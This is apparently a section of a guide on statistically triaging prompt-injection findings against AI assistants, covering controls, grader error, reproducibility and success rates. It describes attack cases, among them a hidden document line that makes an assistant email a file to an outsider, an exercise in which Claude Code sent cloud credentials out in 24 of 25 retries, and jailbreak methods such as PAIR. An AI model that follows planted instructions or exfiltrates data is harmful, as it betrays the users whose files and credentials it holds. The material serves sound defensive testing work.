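In the simplest control, the employee repeats the request with the hidden line deleted from the document. If the assistant still emails the file, the payload didn't cause the email, and the company should look for another cause, such as a badly configured sharing rule.

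A further control replaces the hidden line's text with something harmless of about the same length, still in white on white. This catches effects caused by the presence of hidden text rather than by what it says. A hidden text layer might, for example, confuse the document converter, so that the assistant gets an empty page and searches the employee's other files for something to summarise. That fault would need fixing in the converter. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes similar controls for testing software that detects injections on a screen. They include gibberish with the same number of characters as the attack and a harmless instruction of similar length, because a detector may be reacting to any added text. The harmless instruction is more useful in triage. If the hidden line asks for the date at the top of the summary and the date appears, the tester has learned that the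 assistant follows planted text, but not that planted text can make it send a file.

Suppose the file reaches the outsider in 6 of 20 runs with the payload and in none of 20 runs without it. If the payload made no difference, the six successes would have landed among the 40 runs by chance. Fisher's exact test calculates how unlikely such a one-sided split is. There are 3,838,380 ways to choose 6 runs out of 40, and in 38,760 of them all 6 are payload runs. The two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, with all 6 among the controls, which doubles the probability:

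p = 2 × 38,760 / 3,838,380 ≈ 0.02

A split this extreme would occur about once in fifty such experiments (p = 0.02) if the payload had no effect. This is reasonable evidence that the payload caused the effect, though 0.02 is not the probability that the payload has no effect. With five successes against none, p is 0.047, and with four it is 0.11. Twenty runs of each kind are therefore too few for this test alone to confirm a payload that works one time in ten. If the file had also reached the outsider in 5 of the 20 control runs, p would be 1, and the experiment would give no evidence that the payload was the cause.

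The test's reliability depends on how the tester collected the runs. Payload and control runs should alternate, because otherwise a vendor's update halfway through the day could look like an effect of the payload. The reporter also has to say how many payloads they tried. Someone who tries fifty ineffective payloads should expect about one to reach p = 0.02 by luck, if the event sometimes happens without a payload. The remedy is to rerun the most promising payload with new controls and exclude the runs that led to its selection from the new test.

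Testers can often replace the statistics with a better check. If the tester creates a new email address for each run and writes it only in the payload, no ordinary sharing rule could contain that address. One email to it then shows that the payload supplied the destination, and the controls only confirm that the set-up works. Fisher's test matters when the event could happen without an attack, as when the assistant deletes a calendar entry or shares a file with someone it often shares with. The size of the success rate and how much of its variation comes from randomness are separate questions.

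### When a model grades the runs

Some effects leave no distinctive log entry. For example, someone has to read a summary to tell whether it misstates the terms of a contract, and a tester with several hundred summaries may get another language model to grade them. It helps to give that model as little to decide as possible. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task, uses ordinary code to extract the relevant field, such as the body of an email to one recipient. The grading model sees only that text and a yes-or-no question about it, and two of its three answers must be "yes". This also keeps most of the transcript, including the payload, away from the grader, which is useful because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which injected text led graders to give favourable verdicts.

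A grader makes two kinds of error, and each needs its own measurement. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader marks as successes. Specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. The observed success rate mixes the real successes it caught with the failures it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

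true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12 per cent of runs as successes, the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8 per cent. In 1,000 runs, about 82 are real successes, of which the grader flags 74, and 918 are failures, of which it wrongly flags 46. Nearly four in ten flagged runs are therefore false alarms, even though the grader looks accurate.

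Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader overstates low success rates and understates high ones. For this grader, the crossover is at a true rate of one in three. Most disputed findings are well below that, so uncorrected grading will usually make them look more serious than they are. Even if an attack never worked, this grader would still mark about 5 per cent of attempts as successful.

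People have to label runs by hand to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With 200 graded runs, plus 100 real successes and 100 real failures labelled by hand, the interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a range from under 1 to about 15 per cent for the 8 per cent estimate. In triage, it is often quicker to read every run the grader flagged and a random sample of the rest.

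Measured errors vary widely. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk in which the right answer for every run was known, with 100 correct runs and 300 that each contained one planted fault. A small local model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61 per cent of the faulty runs, but also 33 per cent of the correct ones. It could not detect the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, because it was reading the same text as in the correct run. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 and flagged none of the correct runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself. It always noticed one of the four invented promises that Mohammadi had added to replies, but noticed the other three only once in 42 cases.

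These were planted faults in refund handling, and the graders were small, so the percentages won't transfer to injection, but the method will. A tester can have the grader score the control runs too, without telling it which they are. If it flags a third of the summaries that had no payload, and a person finds nothing wrong with them, those flags are the grader's errors. Mohammadi's last result is a warning for the contract summary, where the error is in the text rather than in any step.

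Graders of injection runs have done better in small checks. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), several models voted on whether the agent had completed the attack, and the majority vote matched the manual label for 95 of 100 agent logs. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents on phone apps, an expert and the grading model agreed on 70 of 76 ambiguous runs, and most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the planted content. But a grader can agree with the correct labels most of the time and still miss every successful attack. If an attack works in 5 runs out of 100, a grader that always answers "no" is right 95 times and has a sensitivity of zero.

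The results for jailbreaks are much worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared automated graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell to near chance. The labels cover only outputs that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the easy refusals and probably makes the graders look less accurate than in ordinary use. The paper also found that an attack that generates thousands of responses and keeps the one the grader scores highest will select for the grader's mistakes. That finding still applies to triage, because a reporter who has a script try payloads until a model marks one as successful is selecting in much the same way.

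The correction formula can't make up for a poor grader. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the corrected rate becomes unstable as the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, approaches zero. The denominator is 0.85 in the worked example, but when Fiedler had one large model grade answers to biology questions, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A tester therefore shouldn't reuse grader error rates measured on a different model's answers, even if that model is the one the assistant ran on before an update. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an older jailbreak experiment in which changing the grader reversed which of two Claude models looked easier to attack.

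A low count of successes is weak evidence that an attack rarely works if the grader misses most successes. If a grader catches only one success in five and never raises a false alarm, an attack that works in 30 per cent of runs has about a 29 per cent chance of producing no flags in 20 runs. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for transaction agents, concludes that a reported rate of 0 per cent cannot set an upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

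### What the report must record

Someone else can only repeat these runs if the reporter wrote down what they ran. The minimum is as follows.

| Record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact identifier, whether the reporter used an API or the product's own interface, and the date and time with time zone |
| Instructions | The system prompt, and any custom instructions or saved memory |
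| Settings | Temperature (which controls how random the output is), reasoning mode, filters, and whether confirmations were on |
| Tools and permissions | The tools available, the account behind each, its scopes, and the sharing settings of every file involved |
| Index state | For RAG, which documents the collection held, when the system indexed them, and which passages it retrieved |
| Transcript | Every message and tool call with arguments, results and errors, from the start of the session |
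| Outcome | The success check, and its result in every run, including failures and controls |

Shaw's test software saves nearly all of this automatically, along with the code versions and which defence, if any, blocked each call. Because the logs were complete, Shaw could rescore old runs under a new definition of success without rerunning the agent. A triager who disagrees with the reporter's success check can do the same. An outside reporter usually can't see a hosted product's system prompt or exact model version, but should at least save the time and any session or request identifier so the vendor can look up the rest.

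Published research often falls short of this. Evertz and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that met their criteria at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 (73.6 per cent) gave too little detail to identify the model, and another nine gave too little for part of the work. None of the papers discussed the problem. Two reviewers assessed each paper against a strict standard, which counted missing snapshot numbers and commit identifiers as well as vaguer gaps.

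Evertz and colleagues also show why the standard matters. They used the secret-key test to attack several dated versions of the same OpenAI models, with 1,000 attempts on each. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.6 per cent of attempts and the next in 16.1 per cent. A report that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could refer to either. For models that people download, the leak rate can also depend on the file. Two distributions of the open model CodeLlama 7B, both compressed to 4 bits per number, leaked the key in 15 and 58 per cent of attempts. These models are old, but a vendor can still change a hosted model without changing its name.

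### Reports written by AI

A record may look complete but describe an attack that could not happen. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a software maintainer's post, discusses reports written with AI that assume a break-in and then present its consequences as a new flaw. In one, an attacker who had already obtained the key for signing cookies could run code on the server. In another, the demonstration called an internal function directly, bypassing the safeguards that normally surround it. The steps in such reports may well reproduce, and control runs won't expose the invented condition because it is present in both the attack and control runs.

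A report about an assistant can do the same by assuming that the outsider already controls the employee's account, or that a developer has put a password in the system prompt. The maintainer asks for a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic conditions, or an explanation of how each condition could arise. Access gained in an assumed earlier breach belongs on the attacker's "before" list. For insecure settings, the triager should check the product's defaults and documentation. An unusual setting may still be real, and the triager should fully investigate a report that depends on a setting the vendor recommends.

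The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* recommends asking how the AI reached its conclusion. The foundation, which hosts open-source projects, treats the finished report as a summary and wants reporters who used AI to supply the prompt, the model and its version, the code and context it saw, the tools it could use, the number of runs and retries, and whether anyone verified the result independently of the model's reasoning. The number of retries is especially useful for an injection finding because it shows to what extent the reporter picked out a lucky result. The prompt matters less if the reporter supplies a server log and working steps, since the triager can check the effect directly. But when an AI agent claims to have run the tests itself, the triager should treat its account as sceptically as the assistant's "I have sent the file" and ask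 for the raw logs.

When a researcher uses AI to find a flaw in an AI assistant, at least two models are involved, the one that searched for the flaw and the one under attack. The report should record them separately. Otherwise a triager may test the wrong model, or mistake the searching model's description of a tool call for the call itself.

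## Repeating the attack and estimating how often it works

A triager who follows a reporter's steps exactly may see the attack fail three times and work on the fourth. Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, showed this inconsistency on a small application, using a payload that told it to answer "Secure" whatever the input. The application first answered "Insecure", and a tester accustomed to SQL injection would have concluded that the application was safe. When Selvi repeated the same input, it answered "Secure". He advises testers to send the same payload, or slight variations of it, many times and to verify every apparent success.

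### Why identical runs end differently

Most of the variation is deliberate. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one according to those probabilities. Suppose that after reading the hidden line in the shared document, the assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to tokens that begin a summary and 0.1 to tokens that begin a call to the email tool. About one run in ten will then start the call. The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

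Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

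The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a machine kept only three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,010. A model server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it splits up long sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can slightly change the probabilities in a tester's run. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical.

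LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds a version of the fix to SGLang, a program for running models on servers. The fix makes models run more slowly, which gives a hosting company a reason not to use it. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of its two repeatable versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of graphics processors also change the output. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning.

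At temperature zero, a rounding difference can change the chosen token only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, so it affects payloads that bring the model close to a tie between obeying and ignoring them. If the assistant has tools, that one token may determine whether it sends an email.

Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero to make a finding easier to reproduce, but this can badly distort the success rate. If the model writes a harmless summary with probability 0.9 and makes the attacker's tool call with probability 0.1 at the product's normal setting, it would write the summary every time at temperature zero. The attack would appear not to work, although it would succeed against about one user in ten. If the tool call had a probability of 0.6, the attack would appear to work every time. To estimate how often the attack works on real users, testers should keep the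 product's own settings.

The system may also change between runs. A vendor can update a hosted model without announcing it, and a success rate more than tripled between the two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Evertz and colleagues tested. A product may also send some requests to a different model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document reporting its tests of the model, describes safety classifiers that can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8. In one of the card's tests on coding tasks, injections succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 and 7.03 per cent against Opus 4.8, both without additional safeguards. If a tenth of a tester's runs went to the older model, the combined rate would be about 1.2 per cent (0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 7.03), more than double the rate for Opus 5 alone. The tester should therefore record which model answered each run wherever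 the product shows it.

Memory and tools carry changes from one run to the next. Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* warns that an injection in an agent's stored memory loads again each time the agent starts. A tester who doesn't clear the memory may count one successful injection many times. The post also notes that a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after a user has approved it. Even ordinary tools return live results, so in the shared-document test, the email sent in the first run is in the employee's "Sent" folder during the second, where the assistant may find it and treat the outsider as a regular correspondent. Before each run, the tester should restore the mailbox, files and memory to the same saved state.

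### One success and a success rate

One clean success, backed by a log and control runs, shows that an attack can work. If the triager then tries it ten times without success, they have good reason to compare configurations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports a much larger test in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. All of the models are therefore vulnerable, but one success among thousands of attempts could still mean a very low success rate.

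To show that an attack works at some particular rate, the reporter needs repeated runs and a way to express the uncertainty. The usual starting point is the binomial model. It assumes that every run has the same probability of success, p, and that no run affects another. The probability of exactly k successes in n runs is then:

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Suppose the file reaches the outsider in 7 of 10 runs, and the reporter claims that the attack works more than half the time. If the true rate were exactly 50 per cent, the formula would give a 17 per cent chance of 7 or more successes, so the result is weak evidence for the claim.

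A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the result. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works well for the small samples common in triage. With p̂ for the observed success rate and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is:

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 successes in 10 runs, p̂ is 0.7 and z²/n is 0.384. The centre is (0.7 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.645, and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.0210 + 0.0096) / 1.384 = 0.248, so the interval runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. With 21 successes in 30 runs, the observed rate is still 70 per cent, but the interval narrows to about 52 to 83 per cent, so the data now support a rate above one half.

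| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Supports a rate above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% | No |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% | No |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% | No, narrowly |
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52–83% | Yes |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% | Yes |

The first row is the result from the control-run example, which was reasonable evidence of cause but leaves the success rate very uncertain.

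"95 per cent" means that if many testers each ran such an experiment and calculated the interval, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate. A more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is easier to calculate but fails when the observed rate is near 0 or 100 per cent. For 24 successes in 25 runs, it gives an upper limit of 104 per cent.

Some vendors set a threshold for how often an attack must succeed, such as the 50 per cent that OpenAI asks for in its bug bounty. The number of runs a tester needs then depends on how close the attack's success rate is to the threshold. If the attack succeeds in 70 per cent of runs, about 25 to 30 runs will show that it exceeds the 50 per cent threshold. If it succeeds in 55 per cent, the tester would need about 385. When the result is that close, a triager is usually better off reporting the confidence interval than arguing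 about which side of the threshold the rate falls on.

The reporter should fix the number of runs before starting. Someone who keeps trying until the attack works, then reports "it worked once in four tries", will overstate the success rate on average. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the average reported rate would be about 26 per cent, because early successes produce very high figures. A reporter who has already stopped at the first success can still use it to show that the attack is possible, but should estimate the rate from a new set of runs.

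Anthropic's containment post describes a controlled internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted it in. In 25 retries of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

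The Wilson interval for 24 of 25 is about 80 to 99 per cent, so this attack was reliable once someone had pasted the prompt. One deceived employee isn't enough to estimate how often employees would paste it. If one in ten did, the attack as a whole would succeed in roughly 10 per cent of cases. The result also doesn't carry over to hidden text in a shared document, where the model would have to follow the text despite the user's request for a summary. Here the employee gave the instruction, so nothing in it conflicted with the user's request. Anthropic says that its defences in the model rely on what the user intends, and that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

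### How repeated tries help the attacker

An attacker can often try many times at little cost. The outsider who has written one document can share it with 100 employees, and each employee who asks for a summary gives the payload another chance. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an attack works with probability p on each try, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N. For an attack that works 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent. That chance first exceeds 50 per cent at the 35th try. A developer who dismisses a finding because it "only works one time in fifty" is overlooking how likely it is to succeed at least once across many users.

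A tester can use the same formula to work out how many runs are needed to see a rare attack succeed. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, (1 − p)^N must be 0.05 or less, so N must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). If the attack works 5 per cent of the time, that means 59 runs. A tester who stopped at 20 would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no successes.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
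|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |

The relevant number of tries is how many a real attacker could make. Some attacks allow only one, for example because a failed attempt shows the payload to the victim. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 system card that repeated attempts also increase the chance of detection. But if an agent reads every new public issue in a code repository, an outsider can try as often as they like. The triager can put a realistic number into the formula and record its source.

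### When the runs are not independent

The binomial model, the Wilson interval and the formula for repeated tries all fail if one run affects another or if the success rate changes during testing. Memory and sent emails left over from earlier runs can make later runs more likely to succeed. Repeated attacks from one account may make later runs less likely to succeed if the vendor detects them and restricts the account.

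Tests can also contaminate one another through shared systems. When Anthropic's staff discussed the working credential prompt in their internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread to notice if an agent picked it up. Similarly, if a tester leaves old payloads in a shared mailbox or document collection, a later run may retrieve the wrong one.

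The order of the results can show whether the success rate changed during testing. Suppose 10 of 20 runs succeeded, and they were the first ten. If the rate had stayed constant, the successes would all come first or all come last in only about one in 92,000 such experiments. A model update or a new filter halfway through is a much better explanation, and a rate of 50 per cent would describe neither half. Spreading the runs over several days makes such changes easier to see if every run has a timestamp.

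Independence also fails when the tries have different targets. An attack may work 10 per cent of the time on one employee's assistant and never on another's, because the second employee has no email tool connected. The average is 5 per cent, for which the formula gives a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 tries, but 100 tries against the second employee would all fail.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reported that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. The tests used an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files. If every attack had a 57 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, almost none would have failed 25 times in a row,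 so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than others.

CAISI also warns against averaging success rates across tasks, since stealing files succeeded less often than the average but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email. The same applies within a single finding, where a hidden line may get the assistant to send a blank test message in nine runs out of ten but the confidential file in only one. A report that claims file theft should therefore give the success rate for sending the file.

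Newer models resist single attempts much better, but repeating an attack still raises its chance of success. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8 per cent on one attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200, citing the model's February 2026 system card. The Opus 5 system card uses a different Gray Swan benchmark and reports success rates within one and 15 attempts. The table compares these results with the rates expected if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

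| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
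| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Every measured figure is below the prediction, and the gap grows with the number of attempts. The Opus 4.5 results would fit if the attack could never succeed on 37 per cent of the test cases and had a 7.5 per cent chance per attempt on the rest. The overall success rates would then be 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 34 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. Other splits could fit these three numbers equally well, but any of them would need some cases to be much harder than others.

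The Opus 5 system card shows the clustering because, for some tests, it reports both how many attempts succeeded and how many scenarios had at least one success. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking on and no additional safeguards, 0.54 per cent of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, and all of them were in one scenario. The success rate was about 7.5 per cent in that scenario and zero in the other 13. If every scenario had been equally easy to break, the attacker would have broken about nine of them.

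A vendor can't use such an average to dismiss a particular finding. If a report concerns the one weak scenario, 7.5 per cent is the relevant figure, and 0.54 per cent understates the problem by a factor of 14. The drawback of the scenario count is that it rises with the number of attempts allowed. The 78.6 per cent for Opus 4.6 is probably a scenario count, because it equals 11 out of 14 and the Opus 5 card uses 14 scenarios for the same kind of test. If so, it isn't the chance that a given attack will work within 200 tries.

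Small differences in these tables also deserve little weight. In the computer-use test with extended thinking off, the attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.39 to 0.43 per cent when safeguards were added. Anthropic attributes the rise to one extra success and calls it indistinguishable from noise. In the coding test against another model, Mythos 5, the attacker broke 8 of 40 scenarios without the safeguards and 11 with them, though the share of successful attempts fell slightly. A few lucky attempts can noticeably change the scenario count when most scenarios have few successes or none, so the safeguards probably didn't make the model weaker.

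"Attempt" means different things in different tests. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker had optimised its attacks against the test scenarios, which Anthropic says real attackers usually can't do because they don't know the target's set-up. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers a newer Gray Swan comparison, in which the success rate within 15 attacks ranges from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that these are 15 different attacks. The figures therefore measure how well a model resists varied payloads, and a triager can't use them to work out what happens when someone sends one payload 15 times.

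Developers publish few comparable figures. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's own comparison with competitors isn't quite like for like either, because it tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and competitors' models through public services that may have had some.

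A large number of successful attacks can also provide much less evidence than it seems. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and then attacked both copies with methods they hadn't seen. In the worst case, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 11 of 40 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

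The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it in new words. The Wilson intervals for the two results, 33 to 63 per cent and 16 to 43 per cent, overlap, so this comparison alone is weak evidence, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. Even so, a reporter with 500 successful payloads may have 500 rewordings of one trick, so a triager should group the runs by variant before calculating any interval.

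## Varying the wording, context and model version

A hidden line that makes the assistant send the file in nine runs out of ten may exploit a general weakness in how the assistant treats documents, or it may work only with that exact wording, one request and one model. Repeating the same test can't show which, so the tester has to change the wording, the request or the model and see whether the assistant still sends the file. If the first small change stops it, the finding may still matter, but the tester has to find out why.

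### A test plan

The tester starts from the configuration in which the attack worked, called the baseline here, and changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Vocabulary, tone or length of the instruction | The requested action, the file and the recipient |
| Language | The language of the instruction | The language of the employee's request |
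| Carrier and position | An email or PDF instead of a document; the start, middle or end of the text | The instruction itself |
| Victim's task | A translation or a list of dates instead of a summary | The document |
| Surrounding context | The document's length, or the earlier conversation | The instruction and the request |
| System prompt | The product's default instructions or another customer's | Tools and permissions |
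| Model version | The previous and the current version | Everything else |

Changing one factor at a time, with two changes to each of the seven factors, takes 15 configurations including the baseline, or 150 runs at ten runs each. Testing every combination of three settings for seven factors would take 2,187 configurations. Changing one factor at a time misses effects that appear only when factors change together, so the tester should add a few combinations that a real attacker would be likely to meet, such as a reworded line in an email read by the current model.

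With ten runs per configuration, a tester can detect only large changes in the success rate. By Fisher's test, a drop from nine successes to three is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but a drop from nine to four is less clear (p = 0.06). Among 14 comparisons against the baseline, one or two may look large by chance, so the tester should repeat any surprising result before trying to explain it.

Each variant also has to remain the same attack. If a rewording drops the outsider's address and the attack fails, the failure shows only that the tester broke the payload. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study of injections against automated decisions, rewrote the attacker's instruction in conversational language but kept its goal, names, amounts and identifiers, and left the rest of the input byte-for-byte identical. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests how models set priorities,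 had one model reword 285 questions and two others check that each rewording kept the meaning and the constraints. The researchers discarded any rewording that either checker rejected, which left 262. One careful reader can check ten variants of a hidden line in the same way.

The tester should list all the variants before the first run and report the result for every one. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) committed its 300 paraphrased attacks to a fixed file before measuring anything, so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results. Without such a list, a tester who runs ten variants ten times each and finds that four always work and six never do can drop the six and claim 40 successes in 40 runs instead of 40 in 100.

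In a RAG system, a new request also changes which passages the search finds, so a failure may only mean that the payload never reached the model.

### Counting runs that share a variant

Suppose a tester runs ten variants ten times each and gets 40 successes. The same total can come from very different results.

| | Even result | Split result |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by variant | 4 of 10 on every variant | 10 of 10 on four variants, none on six |
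| Mean success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Highest success rate | 40% | 100% |
| Variants that ever worked | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 31–50% | 17–69% |

(A real even result would be less tidy. If every variant had a true rate of 40 per cent, about nine in ten would show between two and six successes.)

The interval for the even result is the Wilson interval for 40 successes in 100 runs. That interval would be wrong for the split result because the runs are clustered. All ten runs of a variant end the same way, so the nine after the first add no information. The split result is in effect four successes in ten observations, which gives a Wilson interval of 17 to 69 per cent.

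Most results fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle them by calculating an effective sample size:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per variant, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one variant are. ρ is 0 if all variants have the same success rate and 1 if each variant either always works or always fails. With 100 runs, ten per variant and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number of runs is 100 / 3.7, or 27, and the interval for a 40 per cent success rate is about 24 to 59 per cent. Testing more variants would narrow the interval for the split result, but more runs of the same ten would barely change it.

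Even the wider interval is calculated as if the ten variants were a random sample of the ways to word the attack. Testers usually write the variants by hand, often one after another in the same style, so the interval is a rough guide.

Runs by the same person or team can also be related. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest in which 839 participants attacked an email assistant, teams reworked an attack many times against one defence and then reused the successful version against other defences. The organisers therefore measured the share of teams that ever beat a defence, as well as the share of submissions that succeeded.

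### Mean, maximum and coverage

The mean is the success rate for an attacker who picks a variant at random. The maximum is the success rate for an attacker who can find the best variant before attacking, which is often realistic because anyone may be able to open an account and test the same product. The share of variants that work indicates how long that search would take. In the split result, an attacker who tries three of the ten variants at random has an 83 per cent chance of finding one that always works.

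The highest success rate among the variants is easy to overstate. If all ten variants had a true rate of 40 per cent and each were run ten times, the highest-scoring one would still have 6.4 successes on average. Its reported rate should therefore come only from new runs.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures for jailbreaks that a triager can borrow. The first compares the best variant with the average:

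variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

It is 0 for the even result and 0.6 for the split one. The second, union coverage, is the share of test requests on which at least one variant succeeds. For the shared document, the requests would be different tasks an employee might ask for, and coverage would rise if one variant worked on summaries and another on translations.

Maple and colleagues tested a jailbreak method called PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt to get past another model's refusals. They tried nine configurations, combining three styles of persuasion with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best configuration succeeded on 69 of 100 harmful requests and the mean success rate was 39.7 per cent, but 88 requests succeeded under at least one configuration. They accept that the best rate validly measures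 what an attacker can do, but argue that a defender who fixes only the best configuration's successes would miss the 19 requests that succeeded only under other configurations.

The reported variant sensitivity of 0.425 overstates how brittle PAIR is, because the average includes attacks that stopped after one round. At three rounds, the three styles succeeded on 53, 55 and 69 per cent of requests, which gives a sensitivity of only about 0.14. Running one style three times would also have raised union coverage by chance, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of different wording. A tester can separate them by running a single variant as many times as all the variants combined.

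In another experiment, Maple and colleagues taught models a letter-substitution code and then asked harmful questions in it. The best configuration against Mistral-7B reached 81 per cent, but it left all 26 letters unchanged, so the question wasn't in code. The strongest variant of an attack may therefore lack the feature that was supposed to make it work.

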